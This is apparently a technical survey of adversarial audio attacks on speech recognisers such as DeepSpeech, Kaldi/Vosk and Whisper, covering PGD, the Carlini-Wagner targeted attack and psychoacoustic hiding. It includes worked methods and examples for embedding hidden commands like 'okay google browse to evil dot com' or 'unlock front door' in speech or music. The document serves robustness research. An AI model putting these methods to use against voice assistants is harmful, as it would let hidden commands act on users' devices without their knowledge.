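# Adversarial audio attacks on speech recognition: methods, transfer between systems, and the robustness of large models

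## How speech recognition works and how attacks on it are measured

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) converts recorded speech into text. Dictation software, voice assistants and live captions depend on it, and a growing number of programs pass the transcript directly to a chatbot or a note-taking tool. Current recognisers rely mainly on neural networks. Anyone who can calculate how a network's output depends on its input can also calculate a very small change to the input that makes the output wrong, a weakness that researchers first studied in image classifiers. An adversarial audio attack uses this weakness to alter a recording slightly so that people still hear the original sentence but the recogniser transcribes a different one.

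Published experiments differ in the recogniser attacked, the measure of damage and how much the attacker knows, so comparing two success rates requires checking all three first.

### From sound wave to features

A digital recording is a list of numbers, called samples, that each give the air pressure at one instant. Speech is commonly recorded at 16,000 samples per second. Identifying a vowel requires the pattern of samples over a few hundredths of a second, so most recognisers cut the signal into short overlapping frames and describe each frame by the frequencies in it.

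Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on voice systems, go through the classic recipe, which produces mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCC). Frames usually last 20 milliseconds, or 320 samples at the rate above. A Fourier transform gives the strength of each frequency in the frame. A set of mel filters then groups the frequencies into bands, narrow at low pitch and wide at high pitch, because human hearing tells low frequencies apart more finely. The usual conversion from a frequency *f* in hertz to mels is

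$$m = 2595 \log_{10}\left(1 + \frac{f}{700}\right)$$

On this scale, the range from 0 to 1,000 Hz spans 1,000 mels, while the range from 7,000 to 8,000 Hz spans only about 140. The system then takes the logarithm of the energy in each band, because perceived loudness grows much more slowly than physical intensity. Finally, a cosine transform converts the band values into a smaller set of coefficients, and the system keeps the ones that carry most of the information.

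Some recognisers, including OpenAI's Whisper, skip the cosine transform and work on a log-mel spectrogram. Whisper's input has 80 mel bands, computed on 25-millisecond windows that start every 10 milliseconds, so a 30-second segment becomes 3,000 columns of 80 numbers (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*). Wav2Vec2 uses no hand-designed features. Seven convolutional layers turn the raw samples into one vector about every 20 milliseconds, each computed from 400 samples (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020, *wav2vec 2.0*).

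Feature extraction does not protect the recogniser, because an attacker can calculate how changing any one sample affects the output of the Fourier transform, the filters and the logarithm, just as for a layer of the network. Hand-designed features also allow a second kind of attack. They discard different parts of the signal from those the human ear ignores, so an attacker can look for sounds that people hear as noise but that still produce the features of speech. Abdullah and colleagues note that attacks of this type depend less on the particular network and need little access to it.

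### Four ways of getting from features to text

The oldest design still in use is the hybrid, which joins a neural network to a hidden Markov model. The Markov model is a chain of states, each standing for a piece of a speech sound, with probabilities of staying in a state or moving on. For every frame, the network estimates how likely each state is. A search then picks the path through the states that fits those estimates, forms words in a pronunciation dictionary, and gives a word order that is probable under a language model. Engineers train the parts separately. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (Tabrej, Deb and colleagues, 2025) points out that errors pass from one stage to the next. Kaldi, an open-source toolkit, has long been the standard way to build such systems.

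A CTC model (for connectionist temporal classification) replaces the whole chain with one network. For each frame the network gives a probability to every letter and to one extra symbol, the blank. There are many more frames than letters, so many frame-by-frame strings have to count as the same word. The rule is to merge repeated symbols and then delete the blanks. Writing the blank as a hyphen, "cc-a-tt" and "-c-a-t-" both reduce to "cat", whereas "c-a-a-t" reduces to "caat", which is how the scheme keeps double letters. Even with only four frames there are seven ways to write "cat". Training adds up the probabilities of all of them:

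$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{\pi \to y} \; \prod_{t} p_t(\pi_t \mid x), \qquad L = -\log P(y \mid x)$$

Here *x* is the audio, *y* is the transcript, π runs over the frame strings that reduce to *y*, and *L* is the loss, which training minimizes. The product means that, given the audio, the symbol in one frame does not depend on the symbols in the others. This makes CTC fast, but the network captures little about which word sequences are plausible, so developers often add a separate language model. In *Deep Speech*, Hannun, Case and colleagues (2014) give an example in which the network wrote "bostin" in a question about the weather and their language model corrected it to "boston". An attacker can set *y* to any sentence, and the loss then measures how far the recording is from producing that sentence.

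An encoder-decoder model has an encoder that turns the audio into a sequence of vectors and a decoder that writes the text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{i} P(y_i \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1}, x)$$

At each step, an attention mechanism weighs which parts of the audio matter for the next token. Because each token also depends on the ones before it, the decoder learns a language model during training and usually needs no external one. Decoding is slower, however, because tokens must be produced one at a time. In principle, an attack that causes a wrong token early on can also affect all the later ones, because the wrong token becomes part of their context.

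The newest of the four designs passes a speech encoder's output to an existing large language model. The encoder's vectors take the place of a written prompt, as in SALMONN and Qwen-Audio (Liu, Innuganti and Yan, *GhostPrefix*, 2026). Some of the most accurate open recognisers now use this design. NVIDIA names its own Canary Qwen 2.5b as the most accurate, with an average error rate of 5.63% on a public leaderboard (*What is the single most accurate open-source speech recognition model available*, 2026). Different designs can also share an encoder. Meta's Omnilingual ASR, for example, has a CTC version and a language-model version that use the same speech encoder.

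### The five systems that recur in the experiments

DeepSpeech refers to two related systems. The original is a CTC model that Baidu researchers published in 2014. It had five hidden layers, one of them recurrent, took spectrograms as input, and was trained on up to 5,000 hours of read speech that Baidu had collected and about 2,400 hours from older corpora. Mozilla then wrote an open-source engine based on the paper, but its documentation gives MFCCs rather than spectrograms as the input. For version 0.8.2, OpenVINO, a toolkit for running models, lists 26 coefficients per frame plus nine frames of context on each side. VentureBeat's *Mozilla updates DeepSpeech with an English language model* put the training data of one release at 5,516 hours. According to Mozilla's *Releases*, the 0.9.3 model was trained with artificial noise and some artificial reverberation but still worked best on clear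 recordings with little noise, and it was biased towards male American accents. Mozilla's *Project DeepSpeech* carries a notice of discontinuation, and the code has been read-only since June 2025.

Vosk is an offline recogniser from the company Alpha Cephei, and its established models are Kaldi hybrids. Alpha Cephei's *Models* lists English versions from 40 megabytes, for phones, up to 2.3 gigabytes. The largest was trained on the GigaSpeech corpus, which makes it suitable for podcasts and online video. Vosk is still in development, and Alpha Cephei's *Speech Recognition* announced Georgian models in May 2026. A Bengali Vosk model from February 2026, included in k2-fsa's *Pre-trained models*, is a transducer rather than a hybrid. Transducers are related to CTC but have a small extra network that takes account of the text so far.

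Wav2Vec2, a 2020 model from Facebook AI, learns in two stages. The first is self-supervised and needs no transcripts. Training hides about half of the time steps in a recording, and for each one the model has to pick the true vector from a set that also holds 100 decoys. Baevski and colleagues did this with either 960 or 53,200 hours of audiobooks, then fine-tuned the model on transcribed speech as a CTC recogniser. With only ten minutes of transcripts, it reached an error rate of 4.8% on clean test recordings. Liu and colleagues still cite it as a representative CTC system.

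SpeechBrain is a toolkit that reached version 1.0 in 2024. It contains many models, so a sentence such as "the attack failed on SpeechBrain" has no definite meaning until someone names the model. In *Open-Source Conversational AI with SpeechBrain 1.0*, Ravanelli, Parcollet and colleagues (2024) count more than 200 training recipes and more than 100 pretrained models. The speech recognisers among them use CTC, transducers and other designs, and their training data vary by recipe.

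Whisper is an encoder-decoder model that OpenAI released in September 2022, in sizes from 39 million to 1.55 billion parameters. Its training set contained 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts from the internet, including 117,000 hours in 96 languages other than English. Radford and colleagues filtered out many bad transcripts but did not require carefully checked ones, an approach called weak supervision. Special tokens at the start of the output specify the language and task for the decoder. OpenAI released a third version of the large model in November 2023 and separate transcription models with lower error rates in March 2025.

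### Word error rate

The standard measure of a recogniser's mistakes is the word error rate (WER). One lines up the output with the correct transcript so that as few edits as possible turn one into the other, and counts them:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

*S*, *D* and *I* are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words, and *N* is the number of words in the correct transcript. If someone says "turn off the kitchen lights" (five words) and the recogniser outputs "turn on the kitchen lights", there is one substitution, so the WER is 1/5, or 20%. The output "turn on the kitchen" has a substitution and a deletion, so the WER is 40%. If the output is "thank you very much for watching this video", no word matches, and the five substitutions and three insertions give a WER of 8/5, or 160%.

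The word error rate (WER) can exceed 100%, and some attacks raise it above that level. Liu and colleagues report an average WER of 1.18, or 118%, for one of their attacks, which is more than one error for every word spoken. A WER far above 100% is a sign that the recogniser is producing extra text, since a recogniser that outputs nothing scores exactly 100%.

WER does not reflect how much an error changes the meaning. In a five-word command, transcribing "turn off" as "turn on" adds the same 20% as transcribing "lights" as "light". WER also depends on spelling conventions. Radford and colleagues found that standardising details such as the spacing of contractions reduced WER by up to half on several test sets. An attack paper that skips this step can count formatting differences as errors caused by the attack.

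The WER before an attack matters as much as the WER after it. *Kaldi Gigaspeech Vosk Model Release* (Shmyrev, 2022) reports that the large Vosk model had a WER of 5.64% on LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks, but 40.53% on non-native speech and 48.49% on one set of call-centre recordings. The figures for Whisper's large model were 4.0%, 18.7% and 31.8%. A WER of 45% would be a serious result for an attack on audiobooks, but Vosk's WER on the call-centre recordings was already higher than that without an attack.

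For attacks that aim at a particular sentence, researchers usually report a success rate instead of WER. This is the share of recordings that the recogniser transcribes as the attacker's text. Some compute WER against that text, in which case a lower WER means a more successful attack.

### How faint is the perturbation?

Damage alone proves little, since anyone can ruin a transcript with enough noise. The other half of the measurement is the size of the perturbation, the change δ that the attacker makes to the recording *x*. Most papers state it as a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) in decibels:

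$$\text{SNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{\sum_n x_n^2}{\sum_n \delta_n^2}$$

The sums run over all samples, so the fraction is a ratio of energies. An SNR of 20 dB means an energy ratio of $10^{20/10} = 100$. Because energy is proportional to the square of amplitude, the perturbation then has $1/\sqrt{100} = 1/10$ of the speech's amplitude. At 40 dB, the energy ratio is 10,000 and the perturbation has a hundredth of the speech's amplitude. At 0 dB, the two are equally strong. Some papers compare the loudest peaks instead of the energies, which can shift the figure by several decibels for the same pair of sounds.

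A perturbation with a high SNR can still be audible, because SNR is averaged over the whole recording and the perturbation may be concentrated in a small part of it. If a perturbation at 20 dB SNR has all its energy in one tenth of the recording, its power there is ten times its average, so it is only 10 dB below the average level of the speech. If that part is a pause between words, there is no speech to mask it. Audibility also depends on frequency. The ear is far more sensitive in some ranges than in others, and a loud sound masks weaker ones close to it in pitch or time. Attackers can exploit this by keeping the perturbation below the masking threshold. Of two perturbations with the same SNR, one can therefore be heard as a hiss while the other is inaudible. Listening tests measure audibility better, but they cost more, and not every paper includes them.

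### What the attacker wants and knows

An untargeted attack only has to make the transcript wrong, while a targeted attack has to produce a sentence the attacker chose, which is much harder. A targeted attack is also more dangerous when the transcript triggers an action, such as unlocking a door, because a garbled command usually does nothing.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute exactly how each audio sample affects the output. This is realistic for the five systems above because their weights are public. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the recogniser's output. The attacker can send it many slightly different recordings and estimate the effect of each change from the results. Alternatively, the attacker can compute the attack on a surrogate, a model they can access, and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also fools the target.

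A classic perturbation is computed for one recording, which the attacker needs in advance. A universal perturbation works on many recordings, including ones made after the attacker computed it. It can be added on top of the speech, where it often has to line up with the words, or played before the speech as a short separate sound. When it is played before the speech, an SNR computed over the sentence is not very informative.

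Finally, an attack may be digital, with the altered file going straight into the recogniser, or over the air, with the audio played through a loudspeaker and picked up by a microphone. An attack that works digitally may not work over the air.

### Projected gradient descent

The workhorse of white-box attacks is projected gradient descent (PGD). Training a network means computing how the loss changes with each parameter and nudging the parameters to lower it. PGD leaves the parameters alone and nudges the audio. For an untargeted attack, one step is

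$$\delta_{k+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\big(\delta_k + \alpha \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta L(x + \delta_k,\, y)\big)\big)$$

Here *x* is the original recording and δₖ is the perturbation after *k* steps, both lists of samples of the same length. *y* is the correct transcript. *L* is the model's loss, such as the CTC loss above, which increases as the correct transcript becomes less probable. The gradient ∇ has one number per sample, giving the direction and rate at which the loss changes as that sample of δ increases. The sign function keeps only the direction, plus or minus one. α is the step size. ε is the largest permitted perturbation, and the projection Π brings δ back within that limit if a step exceeds it.

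If ε limits each sample separately, the projection is simple clipping. With ε = 0.002, on a scale where samples run from −1 to 1, and α = 0.0005, a sample of δ that stands at 0.0018 might go up to 0.0023, and the projection puts it back to 0.002. If ε limits the total energy, the step often uses the gradient scaled to a fixed length in place of its sign, and the projection shrinks the whole of δ in proportion. That version translates directly into an SNR. To guarantee at least *s* decibels, one sets

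$$\varepsilon = 10^{-s/20} \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_n x_n^2}$$

which for 40 dB is a hundredth of the recording's own size. The attacker repeats the step tens or thousands of times.

For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces the correct transcript with the target sentence and changes the plus sign before α to a minus, because the aim is now to make that sentence more probable. Only this version is strictly a descent, since the untargeted attack increases the loss. Many targeted attacks use a similar method that replaces the hard limit on the size of δ with a penalty, and minimise the sum of that penalty and the loss for the target sentence. Abdullah and colleagues remark that the properties that make neural networks easy to train also make them easy to attack. PGD is an example, since it uses the same kind of gradients as training.

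### What a room does to sound

Sound from a loudspeaker reaches a microphone directly and also by way of the walls, floor and furniture. The room impulse response (RIR) is what the microphone would record if the loudspeaker gave out one very short click: the click itself, a few distinct echoes, then a dense fading tail. Speech is, in effect, a long series of clicks of different strengths, one per sample. Each sets off its own copy of the impulse response, scaled to its strength, and the microphone picks up the sum. This operation is convolution:

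$$r_n = \sum_{k} h_k \, x_{n-k}$$

Here *r* is the recorded sound, *x* is the original sound and *h* is the impulse response, so $h_k$ is the strength of the echo that arrives *k* samples late. If a room had one echo, half as strong as the direct sound and 50 milliseconds behind it, the formula at 16,000 samples per second would be $r_n = x_n + 0.5\,x_{n-800}$. Real impulse responses have thousands of terms.

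RT60 measures the length of the tail as the time reverberation takes to fall by 60 dB, or to a thousandth of its starting amplitude, after the source stops. If the decay is steady, the amplitude after *t* seconds is $10^{-3t/\text{RT60}}$ times its starting value. With an RT60 of half a second, the reverberation still has a quarter of its starting amplitude after a tenth of a second, so the end of one syllable runs into the next.

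Room reverberation is a serious obstacle for an over-the-air attack. The room convolves both the speech and the perturbation with its impulse response, so a perturbation that depends on exact sample values arrives with each sample smeared over the several thousand that follow. Attackers compensate by simulating many rooms while they compute the perturbation. An attacker can also use the impulse response itself as the distortion, without adding any sound. The recording then contains only the speaker's voice and its echoes, so the SNR, which compares speech with separate added noise, is no longer a natural measure of how much the recording has changed.

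## DeepSpeech: forcing a chosen transcript

An image classifier picks the highest-scoring label from a fixed list, so an attacker can force a label by changing the image until that label scores highest. Forcing a transcript is harder because there are too many possible transcripts for a network to score one by one. The 26 letters and the space can form about 4 × 10²⁸ strings of 20 characters. DeepSpeech instead scores single characters in each frame, and a decoder then assembles the text. To force a sentence, an attacker has to get every character right and in order, without knowing in advance which frames should hold which character.

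In *Houdini* (2017), Cisse and colleagues attacked a CTC model similar to Deep Speech 2, Baidu's successor to the original Deep Speech. They could push the transcript towards a sentence that sounded like the real one, but not much further. In one example, the speaker said "no thanks I am glad to give you such easy happiness", the target was "notty am right to leave you soggy happiness", and the model's output was "no to ex i am right like aluse o yve have misser". They concluded that targeted attacks were much harder on speech systems than on the vision systems they had also attacked.

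Six months later, in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) made Mozilla's DeepSpeech transcribe audio as any sentence they chose. Carlini's web page of the same name has a recording of "without the dataset the article is useless" that DeepSpeech transcribes, once the attack has altered it, as "okay google browse to evil dot com".

### The targeted objective

Suppose a recording says "no" and the attacker wants "yes". If the recording has six frames, the strings "yyeess", "-y-e-s" and "yes---" all reduce to "yes" under the CTC rule (merge repeats, then delete blanks). Hannun (2017), in *Sequence Modeling With CTC*, gives the number of such alignments for a target of *U* letters, with no letter doubled, in *T* frames:

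$$\binom{T+U}{T-U}$$

Six frames allow 84 alignments of "yes". DeepSpeech uses 50 frames per second, so a one-second recording allows about 23 million.

The attacker does not have to pick one of them, because the CTC loss sums over them all. An algorithm computes the sum quickly by merging partial alignments that have reached the same point in the target at the same frame. Differentiating the loss for a target *t* gives

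$$\nabla_\delta L = -\sum_{\pi \to t} w_\pi \, \nabla_\delta \log P(\pi \mid x+\delta), \qquad w_\pi = \frac{P(\pi \mid x+\delta)}{\sum_{\pi' \to t} P(\pi' \mid x+\delta)}$$

Each alignment π influences the change to the audio in proportion to its share of the target's total probability. Alignments that already fit the recording fairly well therefore have the most influence, and the timing can be settled during optimisation.

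Carlini and Wagner wanted the quietest perturbation for which the transcript is exactly *t*. Gradient descent copes badly with that condition, because a transcript jumps from one string to another instead of changing smoothly. They replaced it with a penalty:

$$\min_\delta \; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \, L(x+\delta,\, t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad 20\log_{10}\frac{\max_n|\delta_n|}{\max_n|x_n|} \le \tau$$

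The first term is the energy of the perturbation, the second is the CTC loss towards the target, and the constant *c* sets the weight of the second relative to the first. The bound τ limits the loudest peak of the perturbation relative to the loudest peak of the speech. Carlini and Wagner left the peak out of the penalty because optimising it directly tends to oscillate around a solution rather than converge.

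The attack starts with a loose bound, τ, on the size of the perturbation. Once it finds a perturbation that produces the target transcript, it lowers τ and continues from there until it can no longer find a solution. Carlini and Wagner allowed up to 5,000 steps of Adam, a standard optimiser for training neural networks.

The CTC loss has a drawback here. If the target is "ABCD" and DeepSpeech already writes "ABCX", only the last letter needs to change, but the loss also falls when the "A" becomes more clearly an "A". Some of the perturbation goes into letters that are already right. The refined attack avoids this by giving each frame *i* a loss that stops at zero:

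$$\ell_i = \max\Big(\max_{k \neq \pi_i} p_i(k) - p_i(\pi_i),\; 0\Big)$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the character wanted in that frame and $p_i(k)$ is the score of character *k*. If "X" scores 0.6 and the wanted "D" scores 0.3, the loss is 0.3. As soon as "D" leads, the loss is zero and there is nothing more to gain in that frame. (Carlini and Wagner print the two terms the other way round. This must be a slip, since their explanation fits only the order given here.)

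This loss needs a fixed alignment, and trying every possible alignment would take too long. Carlini and Wagner therefore ran the CTC attack first and used the alignment it produced as the target for a second round. They also gave each frame its own constant $c_i$, because some characters are harder to force than others, and a single constant large enough for the hardest would be larger than necessary for the rest.

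### Results on speech, music and silence

The main experiment used the first 100 test recordings of Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of volunteer recordings. For each one, Carlini and Wagner chose ten incorrect transcripts at random, each short enough to fit into the recording's frames. They counted an attack as successful only if DeepSpeech's output matched the target transcript exactly, and the attack succeeded for all 1,000 pairs of recording and target.

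On average, the peak of the perturbation was 31 dB below the peak of the speech, or about 1/35 of its amplitude. Carlini and Wagner compare this to the difference between a quiet room and a person talking. However, the 95% interval ran from 15 to 45 dB, and at 15 dB the perturbation's peak is more than a sixth of the speech's, which is hard to call faint. The 100% success rate depends on letting the attack use as much distortion as a difficult pair required.

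These decibel figures compare peaks, and the SNR of the same perturbation can be much lower. Pizzi, Pizarro and Fischer (2024), in *Reassessing Noise Augmentation Methods in the Context of Adversarial Speech*, ran the same attack on newer models and reported both measures. For a wav2vec model, the perturbations peaked 35 dB below the speech, but the segmental SNR, the average SNR over short frames, was only 18.5 dB.

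Carlini and Wagner published their recordings but did not run a listening test. On his page, Carlini describes the difference in the "evil dot com" pair as subtle but audible to a careful listener. Cisse and colleagues had run a listening test for their weaker attack. About 100 listeners could pick out only 54% of the altered recordings, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

The refined loss lowered the average distortion from 31 dB to 38 dB below the speech, which cuts the perturbation's peak by more than half, but it also tied the attack to greedy decoding. A greedy decoder takes the most likely symbol in each frame and reduces the resulting sequence. A beam search keeps several candidates and adds up the probabilities of alignments that lead to the same text, so it can prefer a sentence whose probability is spread over many alignments. Because the refined attack makes the target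 character only slightly more likely than the alternatives in each frame, a beam search often produced a transcript close to the target but not identical.

Longer target transcripts require louder perturbations, by roughly 0.1 dB per extra character. Longer recordings seemed easier to attack, perhaps because suppressing sounds takes less distortion than creating them. Carlini and Wagner could make DeepSpeech output nothing with perturbations more than 45 dB below the speech. With a long recording, an attacker can use such quiet perturbations to suppress unwanted sounds and keep the ones that resemble the target. A short recording may not contain enough usable sounds, in which case the attack has to create them.

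They also tested how much text the attack could fit into a recording. DeepSpeech can output at most one character per frame, or 50 characters per second, while ordinary English speech at 150 words a minute contains about 15 characters per second. The attack reached the maximum with a perturbation that averaged 18 dB below the speech. A five-second recording could therefore produce a 250-character transcript, compared with about 75 characters for ordinary speech.

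The attack can also start from audio without speech. Carlini and Wagner altered five-second clips of classical music so that DeepSpeech transcribed them as sentences from Common Voice. This took 20,000 steps instead of the 5,000 used for speech, and the perturbations were louder than those for speech, averaging 20 dB below the music. In an example on Carlini's page, DeepSpeech transcribes nothing from the original clip of a Bach cello suite, but transcribes the altered clip as "speech can be embedded in music".

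### Where the attack breaks down

The attacker needs the complete model and has to repeat the optimisation for every recording. One example took about an hour on a single NVIDIA 1080Ti, a consumer graphics card of the time, or a few minutes per example when ten were run at once. This is fast enough for someone preparing a podcast or video in advance, but too slow to use on live speech.

The fast gradient sign method takes one large step, changing every audio sample by the same amount in whichever direction lowers the loss. This is often enough to fool an image classifier, but it did not force a chosen transcript on DeepSpeech. The loss fell at first, even faster than when moving towards a known solution, but levelled off well before the target appeared. Carlini and Wagner attribute this to the MFCC computation and the many recurrent steps, which make the output a strongly nonlinear function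 of the input. One step could still make a transcript wrong.

The finished perturbations are also fragile. Random noise too weak to affect the transcript of a normal recording was enough to destroy the forced one. Carlini and Wagner could make the attack withstand noise at −30 dB by optimising for it, but the perturbation became about 10 dB louder. Making it survive MP3 compression added about 15 dB, which would bring an average perturbation from 31 to roughly 16 dB below the speech. Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026), in *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, found that an attack computed on a model at one numerical precision is less likely to work when the same model runs at another.

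None of the 2018 examples worked after being played through a loudspeaker and recorded again. Carlini and Wagner accepted that this limited the real-world threat, and expected others to solve the problem. Researchers have since designed attacks for playback, such as the one in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026), which used a portable speaker and a laptop microphone.

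### Untargeted baselines on DeepSpeech 2

Carlini and Wagner required an exact target sentence and let the distortion vary. Armory's *Audio ASR Baseline Evaluation* instead fixes the distortion and measures the resulting transcription errors in Deep Speech 2. Its results come from version 0.13.3 of Armory, a software testbed for attacks and defences. According to Armory's *Scenarios*, the model uses pretrained weights and the recordings are clean LibriSpeech audiobooks. The figures below are word error rates against the correct transcript.

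| Attack | No attack | 20 dB SNR | 30 dB SNR | 40 dB SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, untargeted | 10% | 46% | 46% | 33% |
| PGD, untargeted, with an added echo path | 13% | 96% | 59% | 38% |
| PGD towards a random sentence | 11% | 103% | 102% | 88% |
| Kenansville, untargeted | 10% | 27% | 11% | 10% |

The PGD rows cover 100 recordings each. Even at 40 dB, plain untargeted PGD more than tripled the error rate. Kenansville removes weak frequency components from the speech without using the model's gradients. Tested on 1,000 recordings, it had almost no effect at 30 dB, so most of PGD's damage at that level comes from using the gradients rather than from the amount of distortion.

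The untargeted PGD figures probably understate the damage a perturbation of that size can do. Allowing ten times the perturbation energy, by lowering the SNR from 30 to 20 dB, did not raise the error rate, which suggests that the number or size of the steps limited the attack. Targeting a random sentence of similar length did about twice as much damage at the same SNR. However, the targeted figures do not show how often the model produced the chosen sentence, because a nonsense transcript would score about the same.

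MP3 compression, Armory's baseline defence, did not help against untargeted PGD. The error rates with compression were 53%, 50% and 36%, slightly higher than without it.

A later run, on version 0.15.2, used targets that changed only a few key words, such as "he is a bad person" for "he is a good person". Word error rate hardly reflects such a change, so Armory instead measured the share of transcripts that contradicted the original. This share was 98% at 20 dB, 95% at 30 dB and 53% at 40 dB, and 5% without an attack. MP3 compression worked somewhat better here, lowering the share at 40 dB to 34%.

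### What carries over to current recognisers

The method is still used on newer recognisers because any recogniser trained by gradient descent has a loss that an attacker can compute for a chosen sentence. Pizarro and colleagues use it as a standard test on a wav2vec 2.0 CTC model, two encoder-decoder models and a version of Whisper. The refined loss is harder to apply to other models because it depends on a fixed alignment. *TransferBreaker* (2026), which attacks Whisper and Wav2Vec2 models, uses the ordinary sequence loss instead, since a margin between labels is undefined when transcripts vary in length.

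The 31 dB figure is specific to DeepSpeech, and results vary between models. When Pizzi and colleagues ran the attack on SpeechBrain models trained without added noise, it produced every target transcript on a Transformer with perturbations 56 dB below the speech. On an older type of encoder-decoder, it produced only 88% of the targets, with perturbations 27 dB below the speech. By the peak measure from 2018, which both figures use, the Transformer was much easier to attack than DeepSpeech.

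In 2018, Carlini and Wagner also left open whether a file made for DeepSpeech would fool another recogniser. Abdullah and colleagues later found that such attacks almost never transfer, even between two copies of a system trained with the same data, settings and random seed. Transfer between different designs appears to be at least as difficult. In *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026), four attacks computed on CTC models at 20 dB SNR changed Whisper-small's error rate by no more than about 1.5 percentage points.

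## Kaldi and Vosk: hiding the noise beneath what people can hear

The attack on DeepSpeech followed the gradient of the CTC loss. In Kaldi's hybrid recognisers, a search that has no gradient turns the network's output into text. Two research groups found ways to attack Kaldi despite this in 2018, and one of them also replaced the simple limit on the perturbation's size with a model of human hearing. Kaldi was a worthwhile target because it underlies the classic Vosk models and may also have been used in the Amazon Echo. Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2019) found signs of this when they partly reverse-engineered an Echo's firmware, as described in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*.

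### How a hybrid chooses its words

The search combines the network's scores for the states with the weights of a large graph, which Kaldi builds in advance from four smaller ones: the states that make up each sound (H), the effect of neighbouring sounds (C), the pronunciation dictionary or lexicon (L) and the probabilities of word sequences, called the grammar (G). The file that holds the result is named HCLG. Leaving out the factor that balances the two parts, the score of a path is

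$$\text{score}(s_1, \ldots, s_T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t(s_t) + g(s_1, \ldots, s_T)$$

Here $a_t(s_t)$ is the network's log score for state $s_t$ in frame *t*, and *g* is the log weight that the graph gives to the whole path. Suppose "turn of the light" leads "turn off the light" by 2 points in the acoustic scores but trails it by 5 in the graph weight. The decoder then outputs "turn off the light". An attacker has to give the target phrase an acoustic lead large enough to overcome any such deficit in the graph weight. An ordinary English command is easier to force in this respect than an odd string of words, because the graph already gives it a higher weight.

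### Getting a gradient to the waveform

Schönherr and colleagues left the decoder's search out of the optimisation. They chose in advance which state the network should score highest in each frame, altered the audio until the network did so, and then ran the normal decoder to check whether it produced the target sentence.

To choose the states, the attack used forced alignment, a Kaldi tool that finds the timing that best fits a transcript to a recording. The tool normally locates words that were spoken, but here it found where the unspoken target words would fit best. Where it found no alignment, the attack divided the recording equally among the target's states. This attack fixes its alignment at the start, whereas the CTC attack can shift its timing during optimisation.

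The loss compares the network's output with the wanted state in every frame. Its gradient passes back through the network and then through four steps of feature extraction: a window function, a Fourier transform, the squared magnitude and the logarithm. Schönherr and colleagues built these steps into the network as extra layers, so that one backward pass leads from the states to the audio samples. If $X(t,k)$ is the Fourier coefficient for frame *t* and frequency *k*, the feature is $\log|X(t,k)|^2$, and it changes with the magnitude at the rate

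$$\frac{d \log |X|^2}{d|X|} = \frac{2}{|X|}$$

A change of a given size therefore affects the features most in the quietest parts of the spectrum. Those parts also have the least speech to mask added noise, so an attack that doesn't account for human hearing tends to be audible there.

### Computing a hearing threshold

MP3 encoders calculate which sounds the louder ones will mask, in order to decide what to throw away, and an attacker can use the same calculation to place a perturbation. Szurley and Kolter (2019), in *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks*, break the calculation for one short frame into five steps:

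1. Scale the frame to a standard loudness and compute the energy at each frequency.
2. Find the maskers, which are either sharp peaks or broader, noise-like groups of frequencies.
3. Thin them out, so that only the important ones in each neighbourhood remain.
4. Work out how far each remaining masker raises the threshold at the frequencies around it.
5. Combine these curves into one threshold for the frame.

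Repeating this for all frames gives a table $H(t,k)$, with one limit for each cell of time and frequency. Schönherr and colleagues took their limits from the model used in MP3 compression and compared them with the level of the perturbation in the same cell, $D(t,k)$. The remaining margin is

$$\Phi^*(t,k) = H(t,k) - D(t,k) + \lambda$$

where λ is an allowance, in decibels, for going over the threshold. Suppose the threshold in one cell is 40 dB and the perturbation stands at 30 dB. With λ = 0 the margin is 10 dB, so the perturbation could grow to about three times its amplitude before anyone should hear it. At 45 dB the margin is negative. The attack then multiplies the gradient for that cell by zero and stops changing it. With λ = 20 the cell stays open up to 60 dB, which is ten times the amplitude at the threshold. Cells with more room, and cells with higher thresholds, get larger steps.

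This method scales the steps but does not clip the resulting perturbation. Frames overlap and a change in one cell spills into its neighbours, so the perturbation can exceed the hearing threshold even when λ is zero.

### How well it worked on Kaldi

The target was a model from Kaldi's Wall Street Journal recipe, with more than 80 hours of clean read sentences as training data and a dictionary of over 100,000 words. The table gives results after 500 steps on about 70 speech recordings and 70 pieces of music. Word error rate here compares the output with the attacker's sentence, so a low figure means success. The audible excess is the average amount, over all cells, by which the perturbation passes the hearing threshold. (The formula printed for it has the sign reversed, but the explanation beside it is clear.)

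| Allowance λ | Speech: WER against target | Speech: audible excess | Music: WER against target | Music: audible excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hearing model | 2.1% | 10.1 dB | 1.0% | 4.9 dB |
| 40 dB | 11.1% | 6.5 dB | 13.9% | 3.6 dB |
| 20 dB | 36.4% | 5.5 dB | 31.8% | 3.4 dB |
| 0 dB | 138.2% | 3.1 dB | 77.1% | 2.0 dB |

Hiding the noise makes the attack harder, but good timing recovers some of the loss. On speech with λ = 20, dividing the recording equally gave a WER of 64.3% and an excess of 7.0 dB. Forced alignment improved both figures.

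The paper's headline success rate of up to 98% comes from a separate test that allowed more steps, up to 5,000. Schönherr and colleagues drew 100 random pairs of recording and target for each setting and counted an attack as successful only if the transcript had no wrong words. Two pairs failed in the best case, speech at λ = 40, and nine failed in the worst, music at λ = 0. Since every step adds a little noise, they advise raising λ rather than running the attack for longer.

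The target also has to be short relative to the recording. The best results came at about four phones (individual speech sounds) per second, and the 98% test excluded pairings of recording and target above six. The target "deactivate security camera and unlock front door" has about 40 phones, so at four per second it needs roughly ten seconds of audio. The DeepSpeech attack could fit 50 characters into one second, but the Kaldi attack needed much less computation, taking under two minutes on a six-core desktop processor for a ten-second file.

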